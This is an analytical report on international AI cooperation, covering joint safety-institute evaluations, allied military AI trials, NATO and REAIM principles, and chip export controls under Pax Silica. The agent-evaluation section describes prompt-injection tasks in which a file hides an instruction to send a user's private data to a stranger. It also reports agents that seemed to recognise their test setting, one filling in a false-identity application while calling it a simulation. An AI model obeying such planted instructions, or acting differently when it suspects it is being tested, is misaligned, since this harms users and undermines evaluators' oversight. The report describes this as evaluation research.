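The American and Singaporean teams had given the model the same eight worked examples, yet their maths results were 6.5 points apart. The three teams compared their code and output logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how long the model could reason. On the reading test, the teams had deliberately used different methods. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, and their result was more than nine points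 above Britain's.

Differences of this size would matter a lot in an arms control agreement. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 95 percent on the maths test. Based on the first results, the United States would have concluded that Llama needed them, while Britain and Singapore would not. The institutes could find the cause because they were willing to show one another their code. A rival might refuse, since test code can reveal how a laboratory gets the best performance out of its models. Each side might also suspect the other of choosing its settings to get a convenient result.

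### Testing in ten languages

Only the American institute had tested Llama in other languages, and the model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. The network made language the main subject of its second exercise, published in February 2025. Singapore led the work, which tested two models that outsiders could download and run, Mistral AI's Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

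The organisers began with 699 English prompts from three public collections, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes used people and machines to produce more than 6,000 translations in nine languages, and native speakers checked the results. Singapore put the prompts to both models on its own testing software, and a third model graded each reply as acceptable or not. Each institute then had people grade the replies in languages they knew. Kenya graded Kiswahili, for example, and Canada graded Cantonese and Farsi. When a person and the grading model disagreed, the person's grade counted.

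On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's. Vij and colleagues did not say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but no language was more than about 10 to 15 points behind. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by as much as 14 points.

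The machine grader was less reliable than its overall results suggested. It disagreed with human graders on more than 5 percent of replies in six of the ten languages, with rates of 18.9 percent in Japanese, 15 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. Its most common error was accepting replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The machine grader accepted a reply that mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would require, while the human graders rejected it.

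Human grading also had problems. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to be malicious no longer counted as malicious. Most languages had few graders, and the reported results came from a single run in each language, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of real differences.

In a separate part of the exercise, Britain tested Mistral Large's hacking skills with more than 130,000 prompts and 40 longer tasks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that agreeing on prompts and software at the start was an improvement on the first exercise, because the teams didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards.

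### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, examined AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages or moving money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Singapore led. Testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with imitation tools that could not affect the real world.

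Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others began with a harmless request but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction. The rest were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent could pass by leaving that tweet out.

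The larger model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. The best result in any language, 57 percent, was well below the scores for ordinary conversation in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. English had a small overall advantage, but only because of the larger model. The smaller model passed 35 percent of the tasks in French and 24 percent in English. With 156 tasks, chance can move a pass rate near 50 percent by about eight points in either direction.

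The pass rates also mix safety with competence. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to complete it, and in English about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed during execution. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's team found that hidden instructions were less likely to succeed in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at carrying them out, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. A limit based on today's test results could therefore become misleading as models improve, even if nobody cheated.

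Two more models graded the agents, and they disagreed with human graders more often than the machine grader in the previous exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent, with the highest rates mostly in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The models were usually more lenient than the human graders, though stricter in Mandarin. When a task told an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, they classified the request as harmless.

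A few agents appeared to notice that their surroundings were artificial. This happened at least seven times in English across the two models. One agent filled in an application with a false identity while advising that such "simulations" should be used responsibly. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two downloadable models 119 hacking challenges, normally with ten attempts at each. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. More randomness in the output lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Faulty test environments may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of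 technical faults in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One challenge gave the agent the wrong name for a file it needed. Such faults can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### Who controlled the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Britain and Singapore did this all three times. Canada and Kenya are not recorded as helping to run a model in any exercise, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. For the agent exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and graded them by its own method. The United States did not take part in that exercise.

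Adan and colleagues' records cannot show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run the models themselves. But an institute that only translates prompts and grades replies has to trust the institute that produced those replies. Argentina and Brazil have an equal say in ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, whereas the AI network's exercises are more like a laboratory with several contributors. That may be a sensible way for allies to develop new methods, but a rival would be unlikely to accept it as a way to check compliance with an agreement.

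Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026.

### From safety to measurement

The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name described the network's work more accurately, since its exercises had been about how to test AI. It also made the stated purpose vaguer, because governments can use measurement to help sell more AI as well as to restrain it.

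The British and American governments describe that purpose differently. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says public trust would lead more people and businesses to use AI, which would bring jobs and innovation. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI seeks practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will advocate for American interests in the network. When the United States launched the network in 2024, its fact sheet referred to safe, secure and trustworthy AI around the world.

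The two governments can cooperate on test methods without settling this difference, but it would matter if they had to decide whether to invite China. Chinese participation would help a group meant to make testing comparable everywhere, but it might defeat the purpose of a group meant to counter authoritarian influence.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they begin, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, look for errors, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. These are sound scientific habits, and no member had to give anything up to accept them.

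The members left several harder questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the behaviour it measures could cause harm
- what to test first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish when details of a test could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it

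The question of publication would be especially difficult between rivals. A country needs to know how a rival reached a result before trusting it, but may not want to reveal its own knowledge of cyberattacks or biological weapons in return.

The network completed its first guidance document when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. Three institutes also published answers to open questions in AI measurement, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible but withholding dangerous data and successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised testers with few resources to first ask which decision a result could change. Singapore's institute explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

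The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic grading. It explains how to choose a test that measures the right thing, draw out a model's best performance, keep records and find faults. It recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample, much as the earlier exercises did. It builds largely on a draft by the US agency NIST, which has therefore had considerable influence on the network's methods even though it missed the agent exercise.

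The document does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or how to interpret results. An agreement to restrain frontier AI would most need common rules on these subjects. The network plans to work on agents next. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call, a separate declaration by six countries and ten companies, promised a common evaluation framework.

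### Whether shared tests could slow a race

Comparable measurements would help governments write and verify an agreement on AI. If they wanted to delay any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, they would have to agree on how to recognise such a model. The network's exercises have shown how easily honest testers can disagree, and it was much better to learn this among allies than during a dispute with China.

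Testers can examine only the models they have access to. A government that wanted to cheat could submit a weaker model and keep a stronger one in a private data centre. Inspectors would need another way to find the stronger model, such as tracking chips or electricity use. Testing a model that is already public gives other states no early warning of cheating.

This also limits what the network can do about its own members' companies. The three models it has named were all available for download before the exercises. The organisers warned in February 2025 that the results did not indicate whether a model was safe or fit for release. Vij and colleagues advise developers to pay more attention to safeguards in languages other than English, but most of the exercises' conclusions concern test methods. The exercises most clearly affected the next round of tests. After the language exercise, for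 example, the institutes added a second machine grader and kept the machine graders' results off the human graders' sheets to avoid influencing the humans.

British and American testing outside the network has come closer to the decision to release a model. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, when a developer can still choose to fix or delay a model.

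China is not a member of the network but could use much of its work, because the guidance is public and Singapore and Britain let anyone use their testing software. But Beijing would have less reason to accept the test results as proof that Washington was keeping a promise, since China had no part in designing the tests and one of the network's leading members wants to use them against authoritarian influence. For now, any exchange of testing practice with China has to take place in talks between Washington and Beijing.

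## Cooperation on military AI among allies

Allied defence ministries also test AI together on military drones and aircraft. Some of this work makes military AI more dependable, and some helps armed forces find and destroy targets faster. A single project often does both, so a rival cannot easily tell whether the allies are restraining themselves or arming.

### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon's AI office started the AI Partnership for Defense in September 2020 so that the defence ministries of friendly countries could share their experience. Air Force Times' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021) lists the first 12 partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden. The partnership later grew to 16 defence institutions.

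The Partnership did not develop AI systems when it launched. Stephanie Culberson, who ran the office's international AI policy, wanted to make its members "AI-ready", starting with data storage, which most of them handled badly. She doubted that the United States had kept all the data it collected in 20 years of war in Afghanistan. If ministries solved these problems in similar ways, they could connect their systems the next time they fought together.

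The meetings have covered topics such as data quality and buying AI. At the tenth, CDAO, a Pentagon office, hosted confidential tabletop exercises on responsible use. Confidentiality probably made officials more candid about their failures, but it also prevented rivals from learning from the exercises how careful the allies were.

The Partnership may no longer be active. Its members planned to meet three times a year, and at that rate they would have met about 14 times by the summer of 2025. The meeting that CDAO (2025) hosted that June was only the eleventh, and no twelfth appears to have followed. Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, did not mention the Partnership when he described the office's work to Congress in May 2026, though his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes a digital workspace that the United States, NATO and the EU share to coordinate military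 aid to Ukraine. His office has since become the Super Intelligence Office, after the Trump administration's new name for AI. Soldier Systems quotes him as describing its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain".

### The AUKUS drone trials

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021. Its first pillar is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. The second, known as Pillar II, covers other military technology, including AI, quantum devices and hypersonic missiles.

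Britain and the United States were sharing military AI before the first AUKUS trial. In November 2022, 30 of their experts took a joint "AI toolbox" to an American exercise in California. *UK and US research labs conduct back-to-back AI demonstrations*, published by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, explains that the toolbox gathered data from both countries' drones and ground vehicles, labelled it, and trained models on powerful computers in the field. Four weeks later, part of the team ran the algorithms on a swarm of British drones over Salisbury Plain in England. The experts retrained a model at the ground station and updated the drones in flight.

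More than 70 people from Australia, Britain and the United States took part in the first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial, on Salisbury Plain in April 2023. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), British and Australian drones practised detecting and tracking military targets, and the vehicles on the ground included a British tank and an old Eastern Bloc armoured carrier. The teams retrained models during the flight to recognise something new and shared them, so one country's drones could use a model that another had updated. The announcement gives no figure for how often the drones identified targets correctly. The trial is good evidence that the three countries could exchange models quickly, but not that the models were reliable.

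The purpose soon went beyond surveillance. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports that, in a 2024 trial, drones with AI helped a human operator to "locate, disable and destroy" targets on the ground. The government promised "context-appropriate meaningful human control", a phrase that does not specify how much a person must decide.

### What sharing a model required

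American export controls treat military software and technical data much like weapons, so a company normally needs a licence to send either abroad. A five-year agreement between British and American defence bodies covered the 2022 exchanges, and the three AUKUS countries signed their own arrangement for AI and autonomy in 2024.

Since September 2024, companies have been able to send most defence goods and technology between the three AUKUS countries without individual licences, provided that every party is an authorised user. More than 700 British and Australian organisations are authorised, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Some sensitive technologies still need a licence, and these accounted for about 18 percent of relevant requests in one sample period. Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes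 AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) reported that the United States had removed an exclusion "specific to source code" from the list of these technologies that year. This presumably made it easier to share AI software.

The exemptions did not immediately replace routine licence applications. In February 2026 Australian and American officials exchanged letters encouraging their use, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). Where the exemptions do not apply, the law can bar an Australian technician from even looking at a piece of American equipment, as a researcher complained in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025).

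An army with a legal right to receive an ally's model still has to decide whether to rely on it. A model trained on images of the Californian desert may fail in an English wood, and the soldiers using it may not know what data the ally trained it on. The British-American team therefore wrote "model cards", which build trust in a partner's software by describing an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses and helping users judge the risk of using it for something its designers had not planned.

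### AUKUS in 2025 and 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), a June reply to a parliamentary question, listed what the partners' AI work had produced. They had tested early versions of an AUKUS toolbox and used autonomous systems with AI at Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia, in 2025. They had also developed algorithms to help P-8 patrol aircraft find adversaries more quickly. The P-8 work was further along than most, since Britain's algorithms had already processed data on American patrol aircraft in 2023.

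In 2026, soldiers from the three countries returned to Salisbury Plain for a three-week experiment (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). An operator assigned an area, and up to six drones divided it between them, scanned it and sent back images. Earlier exercises had used only two drones. The teams again retrained models in the field and exchanged them, this time using common standards. Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator, called the AI software "pretty simple".

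Six drones after three years of trials is slow progress for an arms build-up. In April 2026, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress on AUKUS Pillar II "inadequate" and recommended that the three countries add no partners until it had produced results. John Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, admitted in May that AUKUS had "talked too much and delivered too little".

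Healey was speaking in Singapore, where the three governments announced Pillar II's first signature project, a set of sensors, weapons and other equipment that will fit all three navies' underwater drones. Britain is contributing £150 million, and the first deliveries are due in 2027. However, the list of technologies that still need a licence includes classified equipment for underwater drones, so the allies' own law could slow the project. The three governments have promised to shorten the list.

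In October the partners tested crewed and autonomous vessels together off California (Singsit, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*, 2026). Britain then agreed to lead work on three of the underwater devices, including a sonar and a sensor for detecting submarines. In ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros cautions that a successful experiment does not by itself put equipment into military hands. Barros would judge the pact by how long it takes to get from an agreed need to equipment in use.

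European governments have made similar plans without the United States. Britain and Ukraine declared in August 2026 that they would jointly develop and check military AI models. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* says that democracies must keep their "technological edge" as a foundation of deterrence. In November Denmark gained access to a Ukrainian platform for training models, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Denmark sign strategic AI cooperation documents* reports that the two countries also plan to work on new tools based on battlefield data. Britain and Germany announced joint work on military AI the same month, but did not announce a budget or name a specific system.

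### NATO's principles

NATO's AI strategy of October 2021 contains six principles of responsible use, which are not legally binding. Members agreed that military AI should be lawful, that people should remain accountable for it, and that its workings should be explainable and traceable. It should also be reliable, its users should be able to switch it off if it behaves unexpectedly, and its developers should try to reduce bias.

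To put the principles into practice, NATO set up a review board of experts from member countries in 2022. The next year, the board began designing a certification standard that developers could use to check a project against the principles. But NATO owns few weapons, and its members buy and test most military AI themselves, so the effect of the principles depends largely on national ministries.

NATO does buy some systems of its own. In 2025 it acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data from many sources and helps commanders identify targets, and it advertised that the purchase had taken only six months. By Stanley's account, Maven and a related data platform helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and cut some targeting work "from days into seconds". NATO need not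 use its version this way, but an officer with seconds to approve a target has little time to question the software's recommendation, which makes it harder to uphold the principle of accountability.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States tried to extend rules like NATO's to countries outside its alliances through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration asks states to review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their working lives and train the people who use them. It also calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses and for operators to be able to shut down a system that does not work as intended.

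The original text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed that November left this out, though the United States and China later reached a separate understanding on it. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The United States presented its declaration in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. The summits produce their own documents, which are also voluntary. The United States endorsed both the 2023 document and the one produced in Seoul in 2024, while China endorsed only the first.

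The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026. Its document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and thorough testing. It also encouraged states to share information about how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, compared this with more than 50 endorsements after The Hague and more than 60 after Seoul, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

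The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 signatories, including 24 of NATO's 32 members, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. Poland and the three Baltic states, which have particular reason to fear Russia, are also missing. Finland and Norway signed, although they border Russia too.

Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even voluntary ones. Mediafax's *SUA și China se abțin din declarația comună privind utilizarea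 IA* quotes the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as describing a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries advance. He proposed developing military AI and working on its responsible use at the same time.

Refusing to sign such a document can damage trust, even though signing it proves little. Under the percentages used earlier for a statement that is easy to make, a refusal would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a state is trustworthy from 30 percent to about 18 percent. The effect was probably smaller at A Coruña, because so many states refused, some for reasons unrelated to hostility.

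### Whether the cooperation restrains or arms

Supporters can argue that this work makes accidental war less likely. Allies who test a model together may find faults that its makers missed, and a commander who reads a model card may avoid using software where it is likely to fail. One stated aim of the AUKUS arrangement on AI is to make autonomous systems more dependable, according to Luke Pollard, the British minister who described it to Parliament (Pollard (2026), in *AUKUS*). Rules that begin among allies can also spread. Pakistan, a close military partner of China, endorsed the A Coruña document, and China endorsed the first REAIM text.

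The alternative reading is that the allies are building a larger and faster fighting force, and their own descriptions support it. Pollard says the AI arrangement also aims to deploy "winning" systems. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* says that Pillar II focuses on "near-term warfighting objectives" and will support "superiority in the maritime domain". Even work on dependability can look threatening from outside, because a drone that seldom misidentifies a tank is a better weapon as well as a safer one.

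American policy makes the second reading more convincing. The US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, says that the United States is in an "AI arms race". It orders officials to make new commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the political commitments the United States made with its allies are not statutes. The memorandum mentions allies as a source of access, capabilities and investment.

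Chinese and Russian officials have said more about AUKUS as a whole than about its AI trials. When the pact was announced, China's foreign ministry said it would intensify an arms race and damage regional peace. In 2024, when the partners considered bringing Japan into Pillar II, the ministry objected to exclusive groups that encouraged confrontation between blocs. Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, called AUKUS the prototype of an Asian NATO. These statements are weak evidence of what either government thinks about shared AI models, because the early complaints were mainly about submarines and both governments routinely criticise American alliances.

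China's 2021 position paper to the United Nations on military AI urged major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". That position would allow China to join common rules while opposing an allied build-up, as its signature in The Hague suggests. Russia has shown less interest in rules written outside Geneva. It has argued that the UN's talks there on autonomous weapons are the right place to discuss them, and in 2024 it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that the founders of REAIM had sponsored.

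The joint trials have probably done little to change the military balance so far, because they have been small and slow to produce equipment. A Chinese planner would have more reason to worry about the Pentagon's own budget and its use of Maven against Iran. But the allies have also done little to reassure that planner. They share models and test results only with one another, and the United States no longer supports the summits that were open to China.

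## Pax Silica and shared controls on chips

The allies have much more control over advanced chips than over military drones. Companies in the United States and friendly countries design and make most of the chips that train frontier models, as well as the machines that make the chips. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced chips and machines from China. Since December 2025 it has also led Pax Silica, the largest allied grouping on AI, whose members want supply chains that depend less on China.

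### What the Pax Silica signatories agreed

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025. He thought the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to managing the AI economy, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. The declaration covers areas including minerals, energy, chips, data centres and frontier models. Its text appears in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

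Pax Silica creates no legal duties for its signatories, who use verbs such as "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". They also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but Washington cut allies off from American models six months later. The signatories do not name China, although Western governments often accuse it of two things they complain about, overcapacity and dumping. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that when journalists asked Helberg what members would have to do, he mentioned sharing information but gave few other details. He did not directly answer when asked whether they would have to curtail exports to China.

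The declaration mentions trustworthy systems but not joint testing, accident reports or limits on what anyone may build. In June 2026, members and other countries signed a separate statement on AI that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica could therefore build trust between its members as trading partners without making them more cautious about AI.

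### Members and endorsers

The first seven signatories of Pax Silica were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed in January 2026 and India in February. By May 6, when Norway signed, there were 15, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on June 25, during the group's second summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties that week, while MLex reported ten. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, from the American think tank ITIF, puts the total at 25 by August.

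Thirty-five countries signed the June statement on AI, and some reports give that figure as Pax Silica's membership, but signing the statement did not make a country a member. Estonia, for example, signed it and became an observer (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026). Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a joint statement with Washington in January but has not signed the declaration.

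On November 15, 2026, ten existing members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. The ten countries agreed to set up working groups and defined the "sensitive technologies" they want to protect. The definition, which is broad enough to cover much of the civilian AI industry, includes goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage".

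The San Francisco declaration is not binding and provides no funding, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* notes. The EU had not signed it by mid-November. Officials in Brussels had objected to its vague definitions and worried about its effect on the EU's freedom to regulate. According to Italian press reports, however, the EU was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

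### The first projects

Pax Silica's most ambitious project is a 4,000-acre industrial zone for electronics manufacturing in the Philippines, which joined the initiative in April. The two governments had not signed its framework agreement by mid-November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). Opponents say the zone could displace farming and fishing communities.

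The State Department also announced a $250 million fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. Another project, the "Silicon Highway", would use AI and cryptographic records to check cargo, starting in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million for it, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0.

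The UAE has proposed a system to verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The system is meant to reassure Washington that chips in the Gulf do not end up in China. This is the proposal most directly relevant to restraint, since the same system could later help verify an agreement limiting the size of AI projects.

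### Why the members have leverage

An advanced chip passes through several countries, and some production steps have only one or two suppliers. The table shows who leads at each step and their relationship to Pax Silica.

| Step | Leading suppliers outside China | Relation to Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| **Minerals** | Australia, Norway, India | Signatories |
| **Lithography machines** | Netherlands | Attended the launch but was not among the first signatories |
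| **Other machines and chemicals** | United States, Japan | Signatories |
| **Chip design** | United States, Britain | Signatories |
| **Making advanced processors** | Taiwan | Endorsed the principles only |
| **High-speed memory** | South Korea | Signatory |
| **Energy and money for data centres** | United States, UAE, Qatar | Signatories |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's leading-edge processors, including Nvidia's. Both suppliers were outside Pax Silica when it began, and the United States has had to deal with them separately.

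Pax Silica's weak point is minerals, because China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all its gallium, a metal used in some chips. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023, ten months after the first big American chip controls, and added rare earths in 2025. New mines and refineries take years to build, so Pax Silica will not end its members' dependence on Chinese minerals soon.

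The Pax Silica declaration gives the group no power to enforce chokepoints in the chip industry, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers in India called the group a club whose members could do so. The members that have closed chokepoints used their own export laws, after difficult bargaining.

### The bargain with the Netherlands and Japan

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the American equipment used to make them. This hurt American equipment makers immediately, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could keep selling there. Washington wanted the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls, partly to restrict those sales and partly because American companies complained that foreign competitors would take their customers.

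The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan then required export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment from July. The Netherlands required them from September for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which are a generation older than EUV. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. Neither government named China in its rules.

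ASML had far more to lose than most Dutch companies, and the delay let it and its customers limit the damage. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Part of the increase came from ASML filling old orders, but Chinese chipmakers were also stocking up, since a control that takes allies a year to negotiate gives its target that time to prepare.

The Dutch and Japanese also knew that Washington could act without them. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. In October 2023 it restricted two older ASML models that the Dutch rules had left out. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced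 Computing* (2024) extended the American claim to more foreign equipment. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but not South Korea, Singapore or Israel.

Allies could keep control over their own exports by adopting something close to American policy. This produced more coordination than Pax Silica has, but it is doubtful evidence of trust. The United States imposed its chip controls first and sought agreement afterwards, whereas NATO's members debated their 1979 missile decision before deploying any of the missiles.

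### The American rule of November 2026

For years, a large gap in the controls let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent time on them in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", calculated for each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates the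 limit to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, far fewer than the tens of thousands that developers use to train a frontier model.

The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the limit. If the operator of a foreign data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, and systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

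The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the UAE now need a licence unless they involve only approved entities, and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status. Singapore, the UAE and Israel had all signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before the rule came out, but the United States evidently did not trust them to keep its chips out of Chinese hands. The UAE's proposal to verify the location of chips would address this problem.

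The rule came shortly after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, thought the controversy over Huang had driven the decision. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong likewise blamed domestic pressure and struggles between American departments. If they are right, the rule is weaker evidence of a long-term American plan than Beijing might suppose. It would also be hard to give up in negotiations, because a president who relaxed it would face the same critics at home.

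### Whether denying chips buys time

The argument for denying China chips is that computing power limits how fast a country can develop and use AI. A longer lead would give allied developers time to test their models, as supporters of an entente strategy hope, and China might make concessions to regain access to the chips.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough good ones at home.

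However, a lead in chips does not necessarily produce an equal lead in models. DeepSeek released its reasoning model more than two years after the controls began, and only four months after OpenAI's.

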